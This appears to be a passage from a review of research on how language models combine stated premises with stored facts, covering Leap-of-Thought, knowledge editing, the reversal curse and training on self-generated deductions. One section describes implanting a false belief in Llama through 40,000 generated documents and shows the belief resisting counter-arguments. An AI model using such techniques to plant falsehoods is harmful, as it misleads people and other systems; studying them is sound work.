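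RoBERTa had the same pretraining in both cases, so it had probably stored the fact about whales in both. It had learned to treat a hypothesis as false when the input left out a fact needed to prove it, much as RuleTaker's closed-world assumption requires. Training on examples with missing facts taught it to supply them from memory instead. The dataset therefore partly teaches a convention about when to use stored knowledge.

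The training set also has 2,864 examples with no rules, only a true category statement such as "a whale is a mammal" or a false one such as "a whale is a fish". These examples let the researchers test what the trained model had stored. They also trained the model directly to recall categories, so the training covered both halves of the inference and how to combine them.

### The main results

Talmor and colleagues tested each model with the hypothesis alone, with every fact stated, and with the linking fact left out. Half of the hypotheses are true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

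| Model and training data | Test questions | Hypothesis alone | Every fact stated | Link left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Leap-of-Thought | Categories | 65.2% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| RoBERTa, Leap-of-Thought | Parts | 70.8% | 99.4% | 86.9% |
| RoBERTa, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | Categories | 65.4% | 98.4% | 79.1% |
| ESIM, Leap-of-Thought | Categories | 61.3% | 79.8% | 76.1% |

The first row's gain of 23.6 points over the hypothesis alone is slightly overstated, because the model had little training on bare hypotheses. A RoBERTa model trained only on bare hypotheses scored 69.7%, which reduces the gain to 19.1 points.

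The questions about parts are a zero-shot test, because this type of inference was absent from training. The rule is that the parts of a thing's parts are also parts of the thing. For example, a hand has cells and a cell has atoms, so a hand has atoms. RoBERTa did almost as well on these 2,528 questions as on the category questions, and the researchers suggest that it had picked up some of this skill in pretraining. But the same program generated both sets of questions, with the same kinds of distractors, so a strategy that depended on the layout of the category questions could also work on the questions about parts.

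This objection doesn't apply to the model trained on RuleTaker and Twenty Questions, which had never seen the layout. Adding the rule and distractors raised its score from 65.4% to 79.1%. That is nearly ten points below the model with dedicated training, but it is better evidence that RoBERTa can combine a stated rule with a stored fact without learning patterns specific to one generator. It also shows that the model didn't simply carry over RuleTaker's convention of labeling anything unproved as false, perhaps because it had learned to answer from memory on Twenty Questions.

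Another control tested how well a model could predict answers from the layout of the examples. The researchers replaced the subject of the hypothesis with a nonsense word such as "foltopia". RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 55.6%, so the rest of the example reveals few answers. However, a reviewer had suggested that the distractor about the subject might leak the answer. For example, reading that a whale eats fish might help a model work out which rule applies. The control can't rule out this kind of help, because the nonsense word removes the link between the hypothesis and that distractor.

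### Categories or resemblance

ESIM had no pretraining beyond its GloVe word vectors, yet it scored 76.1% with the link left implicit. Stating the link raised its score by only 3.7 points, compared with 10.9 for RoBERTa, so ESIM evidently made little use of the sentence "A whale is a mammal". It may instead have chosen between the mammal rule and the fish rule by comparing word vectors, since words for similar things tend to have similar vectors. That would still be using stored knowledge, but knowledge of which things are similar rather than of which category a whale belongs to.

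The two are hard to separate because they often give the same answer. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate them in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, using four instruction-trained models of two to nine billion parameters. A typical question was whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are daxable. The word "daxable" is invented, so the models had no stored answer. Without training on the task, they were right 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

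The models were also more likely to extend a property to things that people judge similar to the category, such as bees for the category of birds, even though bees aren't birds. The rank correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of each model's internal activity that carries the category judgement. They copied this activity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. It did 80% to 85% of the time on a balanced set of questions, but only 63% to 67% of the time on questions where category and similarity point to opposite answers. The models had apparently mixed category information with similarity information, and RoBERTa may well have done the same.

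A model that judges category membership by similarity will usually be right. It will be wrong on the cases where knowing the category matters most, such as whales, which look more like fish than like most mammals.

### Errors that follow from what the model has stored

If RoBERTa combines stated rules with stored knowledge, it should fail mainly when that knowledge is wrong. Talmor and colleagues tested this by asking the trained model about each link separately, with no rules in the input, and called its answers the model's "beliefs". For the whale question, they checked whether the model accepted "A whale is a mammal" and rejected "A whale is a fish".

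Leap-of-Thought also introduces a second dataset, IMAGINARY. RoBERTa might already favor an answer about whether whales have belly buttons, and this could influence its output regardless of the rule. In IMAGINARY, the hypotheses are therefore about made-up groups, such as "A toucan is a group-1", and the rules give conditions for membership. One rule puts anything that often has a wing in group 1, while another excludes anything that is a material, such as wood. The model has to work out which of several conditions, involving categories, parts and sizes, is true of toucans.

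A separate RoBERTa trained on this data scored 52.3% when given only the hypothesis, little better than guessing. With every fact stated, it scored 99.0%. The table shows both models' scores when the links were implicit.

| The model's beliefs about the links | Categories | Imaginary groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right about every link | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Right about some links, wrong about others | 70.0% | 66.3% |
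| Wrong about every link | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| *All questions* | *88.8%* | *76.9%* |
| *All questions, after stating the facts the model had wrong* | *98.3%* | *94.1%* |

The scores of 13.0% and 7.1% are the most informative, because a model that was guessing would get about half of these questions right. RoBERTa got nearly all of them wrong because it reasoned consistently from false premises. For example, if it takes a whale for a fish, it applies the rule about fish and gives the wrong answer.

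The group with both beliefs wrong is small, though. Each category question depends on two beliefs, and the researchers had to correct 17% of them. Together with the accuracies, this implies that the three groups make up about 69%, 28% and 3% of the questions:

0.69 × 99.7 + 0.28 × 70.0 + 0.03 × 13.0 ≈ 88.8

The 13.0% figure therefore comes from roughly 40 questions, which is still enough to rule out guessing. The similar result on the imaginary groups makes it more convincing.

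Stating the correct facts cut the error rate on the category questions from 11.2% to 1.7%, so most errors came from missing knowledge rather than from a failure to apply the rules. But this step turns the questions on which RoBERTa had wrong beliefs into questions with stated links, which it was already known to answer almost perfectly. The improvement therefore adds little evidence about how the model used the facts that stayed implicit.

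The analysis also can't separate knowledge of categories from similarity between words. If the vectors for "whale" and "fish" are close, the model may both label "a whale is a fish" as true and apply the rule about fish. The first output would then predict the second even if the model didn't use it to reach the second. IMAGINARY weakens this explanation because many of its conditions concern parts or sizes, which are harder to judge from how similar two words are.

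### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

RoBERTa may be able to use almost any fact it can recall about common categories, as the 99.7% score suggests, but this isn't true of stored facts in general. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes *active* facts, which help a model learn something new, from *inert* ones, which it can only recall.

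Researchers took relations that a model had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on pairs such as Paris and crab, without explaining where the labels came from, and tested it on held-out places such as Munich. The model can get Munich's label right only by using its stored knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

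Across eleven open models and 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how well a simple linear classifier could predict the original answer from the pretrained model's internal vector for the subject. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92, and it was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model recalled the relation, how often the relation's subjects appear in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

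The errors resemble RoBERTa's. A fine-tuned model that labelled Munich "zebra" had in effect placed the city in Asia. Such mistakes matched the linear classifier's top guesses more often than they matched the pretrained model's own answers. A model's answers to direct questions are therefore an imperfect guide to the knowledge it will use. Mehri and Schütze's result may not fully carry over to Leap-of-Thought, because they studied facts that a model has to use while learning a new relation, whereas Leap-of-Thought supplies the new rule in the input.

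### Counting members of a group

Talmor and colleagues tried a second type of inference that combines counting with recall. They took lists of band members, children, company founders and similar groups from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each input states how many members a group has and names some of them, and the model judges whether another person is a member.

For example, the model may have to judge whether a person was a Beatle, given an input that says the band has four members and names some or all of them. If the input names all four, the model can reject anyone else by counting. If it names only two, the model has to remember whether the person was in the band. Distractors give the sizes and members of other groups. Without them, the model learned to count the sentences and ignored their content.

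When the list was complete, RoBERTa was right 99.7% of the time. It still answered "false" when some of the listed members were not real members. If the input named Mick Jagger as a Beatle, the model counted him. This is the right way to treat a stated premise, but it means the model did not check the list against its stored knowledge.

When the list was incomplete, accuracy rose from 64.1% with the hypothesis alone to 73%. Counting can't directly explain this gain, because true and false answers are equally common for incomplete lists. The listed names may have helped the model judge who belongs with them. One reviewer suggested that the model might reject Mick Jagger simply because its internal representation of him is far from those of Ringo Starr and John Lennon.

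The researchers also tested whether the model used the stated total by deleting it from the test questions. Accuracy on incomplete lists fell from 73% to 64.4%, so the model was using the total. However, they appear to have tested the same trained model, which had never seen an input without a total. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar format, which is why the reviewer had recommended retraining the model.

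They also varied which members the input listed. When a quarter of the members were listed, naming the ones RoBERTa was least sure about, instead of the ones it was most sure about, raised accuracy by 5.5 points. When three quarters were listed, the gain was 2.7 points. This fits the idea that the model recalled the unlisted members from memory, because it did better when the input supplied the ones it was less sure about.

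### Mixing skills in one question

The experiments so far trained and tested one type of inference at a time. To test whether a model could combine types, Talmor and colleagues wrote 185 questions by hand. Some required a category fact and a count, and others required a category fact and a comparison of sizes, ages or years. The team trained RoBERTa on several data mixtures, none of which included size or age comparisons.

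| Training data | All questions | Category and count | Category and size | Category and age or year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 62.7% | 28.0% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| Counting | 66.5% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 69.6% |
| RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 69.2% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| Categories, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 73.5% | 48.0% | 63.6% | 73.9% |
| Counting, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 70.8% | 88.0% | 59.1% | 52.2% |
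| All four | 85.4% | 84.0% | 81.8% | 73.9% |

The model trained on all four datasets scored 85.4%, much better than any other. None of the training questions combined skills in this way, so the result supports the claim that the model can combine skills it learned separately. The researchers chose questions that RoBERTa got wrong from the hypothesis alone, so the model scored only 34.6% without the stated facts. A model that reversed its answer whenever it saw extra statements would therefore score 65.4%, well below 85.4%.

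The separate columns are less reliable because their percentages imply groups of only 25, 22 and 23 questions, so one question changes a score by at least four percentage points. The highest score on categories and counts, 88%, came from a model with no Leap-of-Thought category training. It got one more question right than the model trained on everything. RoBERTa may have already learned categories in pretraining and needed training only in counting.

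Talmor and colleagues also ran a larger test with questions generated from templates. In one template, the input states that physical things are made of matter, that matter contains protons, and that energy doesn't. The model has to decide whether a frog, a mountain or light contains protons. Replacing the words gave 32 versions, on which the model's accuracy rose from 25% to 96.9% (31 of 32). On a second template, about lifespans, it rose from 50% to 90%. These results show that the model was not relying on the wording of a single question, but two templates cover few kinds of reasoning.

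### How systematic the reasoning is

The researchers use "systematically" in the paper's title to mean that a model applies the rules predictably, so it succeeds when it has the necessary knowledge and fails when it doesn't. The belief analysis supports this for the questions they tested, and the results on imaginary groups show that the models can do it without already knowing the answers. Whether this holds more widely is uncertain, because most of the questions are alike in several ways.

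The questions have only two possible answers, so a model can often guess correctly. If the model solved some of the imaginary-group questions and guessed the rest, a score of 76.9% would mean that it had solved 54% of them. The category questions narrow the task further, because one statement supports the hypothesis and another opposes it. The model only has to decide which category fits the subject better, without having to retrieve the right one from thousands.

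The sentences also come from templates. Rewording had sharply lowered a RuleTaker model's scores, and a reviewer asked for a test of Leap-of-Thought on natural sentences. The 185 hand-written questions partly meet that request, although the people who wrote them knew what the model was supposed to do. Another reviewer noted that the category questions never need more than two hops, only one of them implicit. A model could answer these questions and still fail when it has to supply two implicit hops in a row.

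*COMPS* (2022) also reports that pretrained models with no special training on distractors were substantially worse at applying a category's properties to its members when the input contained distracting information. RoBERTa, by contrast, had been trained on the same four kinds of distractors that appeared in its test. The SimpleLogic experiments later showed that a model can do much worse when the problems come from a different generator than its training data, even if the logic is the same.

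None of this accounts for all the results. The model trained on RuleTaker and Twenty Questions gained 13.7 points from the rules without training on the generator's examples, and RoBERTa's wrong answers followed from errors in its stored knowledge. It is therefore likely that the models often combined a stated rule with stored knowledge. These results don't show that the models would do so for every rule, or that the knowledge took the form of a fact about categories.

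### Faults in the test set

The quality of the test set is another concern. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reused the test set's 1,289 examples but discarded 593 (46%). Some are mislabeled, such as "A flower is a plant", which is marked as never true. Others have no clear answer, such as "A plant is not a tall plant".

These faults affect the scores in different ways. A model that sees only the hypothesis "A rose is a plant" may answer correctly and be marked wrong. If the input first states that a flower is not a plant, the same model can be marked right for concluding that a rose isn't a plant either. The score of 65.2% for the hypothesis alone may therefore understate what RoBERTa knew, which would exaggerate how much it gained from the rules. RoBERTa's score of 99.7% with every fact stated, on the other hand, means that it followed the input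 even where the input was false, as a model should on a test of inference.

Ward and colleagues tested whether models hold consistent beliefs. They asked each model about the rule, the link and the conclusion in three separate questions, with no facts in the input. If a model accepted that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, for example, they checked whether it also accepted that a blackbird has wings. They defined a model's *coherence* as the share of such cases in which it accepted the conclusion.

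| Model | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 91.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-trained | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| Claude 2.0 | 71.0% | 72.6% |

GPT-4 rejected about 15% of the conclusions that followed from things it had accepted. Some of these rejections may be sensible, since many general statements have exceptions. A model could also score high on coherence without making inferences, if it had learned each fact separately. Accuracy and coherence had a correlation of 0.83 across the models, as one would expect if both depended largely on how many facts a model knows. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had earlier used the dataset to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes the conclusions the model draws from it.

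### Stated rules and stored facts in newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of the original Leap-of-Thought test on a model from 2025 or 2026, but related experiments also require models to combine stated premises with stored knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal premise and asked a yes-or-no question that also required something the models already knew. For example, they stated that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables and asked whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. The models had to supply the fact that vegetables are healthy.

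When the premise added new information like this, accuracy was between 60% and 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations raised its accuracy to about 90%. The scores before fine-tuning are surprisingly low for such capable models, and the wording may partly explain this. The question was whether one event "logically" causes another, and a careful reader could answer that eating vegetables doesn't guarantee better health. The models are also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. The gain from so few examples suggests that GPT-4o already had the ability it needed and mainly learned how to interpret the questions.

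Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found that a model can use a category it has never seen named. They continued the pretraining of two models with about a billion parameters each and mixed in sentences about eight invented things. They never stated which things belonged together, but things in the same category shared more properties. In the prompt, they then gave one thing a new property and gave more distant things other properties. After a few repetitions of the prompt's examples, the models rated the new property as more likely for another member of the same category than the properties of the more distant things.

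This inference is weaker than the one about whales, because learning that one mammal has a belly button makes it more likely that another does but doesn't entail it. The experiment shows that the stored link between two things can be a pattern of shared properties, not only a sentence the model could recite, such as "A whale is a mammal." This suggests that the distinction between belonging to a category and resembling its members may be less sharp inside a model than in logic.

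### Correcting a model by telling it a fact

Talmor and colleagues hoped their method would let users correct a model without retraining it. For example, if a model answered that whales don't have belly buttons, a user could correct it by stating that mammals have belly buttons. If the system stored that statement and retrieved it for later questions, the statement could also prevent errors about dogs and other animals the model classed as mammals.

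Leap-of-Thought compares giving the model a new statement to "one-shot learning". A reviewer objected that "learning" is misleading, because the model's parameters don't change and it only responds to a longer input. The benefit therefore depends on retrieving the right statement each time, which the experiments didn't test. The paper also warns that users could teach the system false rules, so someone would have to monitor what it stores.

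*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022) describes TeachMe, a system that answers a question with a chain of entailments leading to the answer. If the answer is wrong, the user looks through the chain for the mistaken belief and corrects it. TeachMe stores the correction in a memory and uses it for later questions without retraining the model.

A correction is most useful when the model is confidently wrong, but it then contradicts what the model has stored. Yamin and colleagues found this the hardest case. When premises contradicted common knowledge, such as that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, accuracy fell to about 50%, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. In contrast, Sobotka and colleagues found that their small models abandoned a learned grouping once the prompt contained enough examples of a different one. Those models had learned groupings of invented things, while Yamin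 and colleagues contradicted facts that would have appeared many times in a model's training data. Yamin and colleagues also suspect that companies' efforts to make their models factual make the models less likely to accept premises that seem false.

To study this without such influences, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts. They then fine-tuned them on questions that came with a changed fact, relevant to some questions and irrelevant to others. The models first learned to repeat whatever the changed fact mentioned. They never became good at ignoring it when it was irrelevant, although such questions made up a third of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers mixed the same kind of question into pretraining instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest group.

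## Adding or changing one fact and testing what follows from it

Talmor and colleagues corrected RoBERTa by stating a fact in its input. Fine-tuning can store the fact in the model's parameters instead. If a model has learned to infer, training it on the fact that a viper is a vertebrate should also change its answers about whether vipers have brains. In experiments since 2021, training on a fact alone has changed answers about its consequences only weakly, if at all. Most of the successful remedies involve working out the consequences in advance and training the model on them too.

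### Correcting one belief at a time

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues took pairs of statements from Leap-of-Thought, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". The first statement in each pair is true. Combined with an unstated rule, here that vertebrates have brains, it determines whether the second is true. The researchers fine-tuned a small RoBERTa to label statements like the second as true or false, without showing it the first.

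RoBERTa labelled 85.6% of the second statements correctly when it accepted the linked fact, and 58.3% when it rejected the fact. The gap could exist because RoBERTa was more accurate about some animals than others. To test whether accepting a fact improved accuracy on the linked statement, Hase and colleagues took each fact that RoBERTa wrongly rejected and trained the model until it accepted the fact. They then checked the linked statement and a sample of unrelated ones, and restored the old weights before the next correction. They also tried making ten corrections in a row before checking.

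They compared ordinary gradient descent with a *learned optimiser*, a second network trained to turn the loss gradient into a weight update that corrects one answer and changes few others.

| Method | Corrections before checking | Corrected fact accepted | Linked statement right | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 100% | 72.5% | 95.5% |
| Learned optimiser | 1 | 100% | 75.5% | 94.9% |
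| Gradient descent | 10 | 100% | 61.3% | 82.6% |
| Learned optimiser | 10 | 100% | 50.5% | 74.0% |

A single correction with the learned optimiser raised accuracy on the linked statements by 17 points, from 58.3% to 75.5%, so the correction did carry over to some of them. After ten corrections, the gain had nearly or completely disappeared. Rewarding the learned optimiser for getting linked statements right didn't help.

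The 17-point gain is also less impressive because reversing one answer can change many unrelated ones. Hase and colleagues reversed each of RoBERTa's 8,642 answers in turn and recorded which others changed. On average, one reversal changed about 1,120 others, or 13%, and the researchers could see no reason for the connections. If reversing answer A changed B, and reversing B changed C, reversing A changed C only 24% of the time.

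### Adding premises during pretraining

Hase and colleagues changed RoBERTa's answers after pretraining, but models acquire most of their facts during pretraining. BERT might learn that robins can fly by inferring it from "birds can fly" and "robins are birds", or only because "robins" and "fly" often appear together. In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) added premises to BERT's training text to test whether it makes such inferences during pretraining.

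They pretrained the smaller BERT from scratch for a million steps and saved a copy every 50,000 steps. From Leap-of-Thought they took 711 sets of three statements, such as "A boat has a hull", "A canoe is a boat" and "A canoe has a hull". At each saved copy, they put 20 premises into a batch of ordinary training text, made one update, and measured how much the probability of the right word in each conclusion had changed:

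change = log p(word after the update) − log p(word before the update)

If the probability of "hull" rose from 0.0010 to 0.0012, its log probability would rise by 0.18. An update might make many words more likely, so each example had a control word taken from a neighbouring category. For robins, the control for "fly" might be "swim", which is true of fish. After training on "birds can fly", a model that infers should raise the probability of "fly" more than that of "swim", and the difference should grow as the model learns to reason during pretraining.

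The updates did teach BERT the premises, since the right word in a premise gained more probability than its control word. But late in pretraining, updating on a statement about the category raised the probability of the right word in the conclusion no more than that of the control word. Updating on the category link, such as "robins are birds", raised the control word's probability more. This could be because the control words started with lower probabilities, but the words' rankings among BERT's predictions showed no clear difference either. Porada and colleagues concluded that BERT acquires this kind of knowledge from which words occur together, not from systematic inference.

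After fine-tuning, the same BERT scored 89% on Leap-of-Thought's implicit questions, about as well as Talmor and colleagues' RoBERTa. So it could learn to apply a rule about birds to robins when the rule was in its input, even though training on the rule did not lead it to the conclusion about robins. The experiment covered only one type of inference and one update at a time, so it doesn't rule out a slower effect from training on a premise many times.

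### Edits that don't spread and facts that don't reverse

*Knowledge editing* methods change one stored fact without retraining the whole model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which tests what else changes after an edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Nicholas's sibling and include Nicholas when listing the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

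Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. Three editing methods still averaged 38% to 66% across six kinds of test. A simple alternative left the parameters unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than the editing method ROME. It was not reliable for logical consequences, on which GPT-3 scored between 31% and 69%, partly because it often declined to answer. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that edits can still lead to illogical conclusions, although one method, which changes the neurons associated with a fact, does relatively well on connected facts.

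Language models can fail to learn even the simplest consequence of a fact they are trained on. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded in 30 different ways. When the training sentences gave a description and then a name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they gave the name first, it never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. Yet models can easily reverse such a statement when it is in the prompt.

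The training objective partly explains why models fail to reverse facts. GPT-3 learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that starts with a name trains it to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, whose training objective involves filling in missing text, reversed about 80% of such facts, while Llama reversed none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals, but the models didn't have to infer the missing direction because the training text supplied it.

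### Training on a model's own deductions

A more general remedy uses a model's ability to draw inferences from its input. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write its own training data in three steps:

1. Give the model a starting statement and prompt it to write others that follow from it or contradict it. From "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", it might write "The UK is famous for country music".
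2. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, and choose the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent.
3. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

The second step can overturn the starting statement. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan" and 0.1 to its consequence, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji". (These numbers are invented.)

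| Starting statement | Consequence | Combined probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | No |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Yes |

The most probable consistent choice is that both are false, although the model had rated the first as more likely true than false. On a test of factual claims, accuracy was 83.5% after training on statements the model had generated and labelled itself, 77.5% without the consistency check, and 71.7% with prompting alone.

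To teach a new fact, the researchers fix the starting statement as true. They tested this on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining a new fact with others. For example, a model told that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should name Akshata Murthy as the prime minister's wife. In the best versions, the model recalled related facts, then combined them with the new one.

| Method | Accuracy after 10 new facts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
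|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT, an editing method | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct consequences | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuning on consequences that use related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuning on both kinds of consequence | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Training on consequences helped in every column, though accuracy was low with many new facts. The same approach raised accuracy on reversed questions about parents and children from 2.2% to 48.3%, using a prompt not designed for reversals. On two other sets of reversals, it reached only 10.7% and 15.7%.

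These gains may reflect recall rather than better inference. Llama drew the conclusions while the premises were in its input and was then fine-tuned on them. The gain is largest for consequences that bring in related facts, which are most likely to match the test questions.

### Learning from the input and learning by fine-tuning

Comparing stating a fact with training on it can be unfair if the two methods get different information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in its prompt as in finetuning. Some of the material was real facts about animals and objects with nonsense words substituted, which rules out recall from pretraining. For example, "gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals" and "abmes are rony" for "mammals are warm-blooded". From these, the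 model should infer that gruds are rony, which is the same kind of inference as the one about whales and belly buttons.

Gemini reversed nearly every fact about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities when the whole dataset was in its input, but almost none after fine-tuning. The difference was smaller on the nonsense animals, where fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings, for example, can associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles", so some apparent reversals may be associations of this kind.

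Lampinen and colleagues then added inferences to the training data in two ways. The *local* method prompted a model to rephrase and reverse one sentence at a time. For example, it should turn "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". The *global* method put the whole dataset in the prompt and asked for everything that followed from one document given the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset greatly improved performance on reversals and on inferences that join two facts, and in many cases it worked better than giving the model the original dataset in its input. Questions about a category that appeared in only one training fact stayed difficult, even with that fact in the input. The local prompt also gave reversals as examples, so the model succeeded on reversals partly because the researchers knew what the test would require.

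*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) compared kinds of fine-tuning data using 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) × *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the news helped little. Training on its implications helped more, and training on the model's own questions and answers worked best. For larger models, this last method nearly matched putting the news in the input on mathematics and coding questions.

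Park and colleagues also found that placing the news item before each question and answer in the training data removed almost all the benefit. They suggest that when a model can already work out the answer from the news in its input, the loss on the answer is low, so training barely changes the parameters. Good inference from the input can therefore keep the model from storing the conclusion. The same could happen with a textbook that states a definition and then applies it.

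Two 2026 papers build on SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, lists its implications and trains on the list. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* lets the model write its own instructions for generating the training data. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* uses SEAL's implication prompt unchanged and trains on up to 30 generated sequences per passage, along with the passage itself.

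### Thousands of documents about one false fact

Training a model on enough varied documents about a fact can make that fact affect its answers to distantly related questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about a single false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Without mentioning the claim, they then asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries or asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The trained models' answers were often consistent with the false temperature, but answers from models changed by an editing method mostly weren't.

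These results are hard to explain if models can only repeat the sentences they learn. But the training documents were generated from a description of a world in which the claim was true, and that description included supporting reasons and possible consequences. Some of the inferences were therefore already in the training data, much as in Deductive Closure Training. The variety of the documents also helped, since training on paraphrases of the description generalized less well.

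A fact in a model's parameters can be harder to reason from than one in the input, but these tests show that it can also be harder to dislodge. A strongly worded prompt also made Llama use the false claim in indirect questions, but the prompted model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. The trained models usually kept it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity does. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that training a model to adopt facts from its prompt worked better than prompting alone, but that the model still resisted counter-arguments less than models trained on documents about each fact.

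### Recalling the premises before answering

Adding a fact's consequences to the training data has to be repeated for every new fact. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out relevant facts from memory before answering. They first fine-tuned it on two separate sets of invented facts, then used reinforcement learning on the first set only, rewarding correct answers reached through written reasoning. For comparison, they trained another version on added inferences, also from the first set only.

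On the second set, the added inferences did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned conclusions about the first set, or how to state them, but not how to draw conclusions from other stored facts. Written reasoning did nearly as well on the second set as on the first. On inferences that join two facts from the first set, it did almost as well as the model did when all the facts were in its input.

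A model can succeed on Leap-of-Thought and still hold many facts whose consequences it has never drawn. BERT and RoBERTa could apply a stated rule to a stored fact, but they did this when computing an answer from an input. Fine-tuning only makes the training text more probable, and the loss doesn't require the model to work out what that text implies. Written reasoning helps because it moves stored facts into the input, where the model can use them as premises.

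A model can give a wrong answer because it failed to recall a premise, rather than because the inference failed. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that two models trained identically on new facts could differ in how well they retrieved those facts, depending on which forms of question they had practised earlier. A test of consequences should therefore first check that the model can recall the premises in the form the inference needs.

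In one test of strict reversal, Gemini was asked who was the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, after learning the fact only from name to description. In its written reasoning, it went through fictional celebrities one by one, recalled each one's description and compared it with the question. This avoids the reversal, because the model uses every fact in the direction in which it learned it. The method succeeded more often than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but Chaudhry and colleagues found that accuracy on a single attempt was still low. The model has to include the right name among its candidates, and it sometimes misremembered the descriptions it was checking.

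## Entailment and logic data in the training of large language models

Training on MNLI before fine-tuning on RTE raised BERT's RTE score by 13 points, but that of the better-pretrained RoBERTa by only three. In 2024, brief training on generated logic problems still improved a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of logic, coding and, to a lesser extent, mathematics, even though large language models are pretrained on far more text than BERT or RoBERTa. Some of the gains shrink sharply when the prompt includes examples of how to answer, so it is less clear how much of the improvement was new ability.

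### NLI as one task among many

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as requests in ordinary language. An SNLI pair might become a prompt containing both sentences, the question of whether the second follows from the first, and the possible answers. Because the model writes its answer as text, it doesn't need a new output layer for each task, unlike BERT in STILTs.

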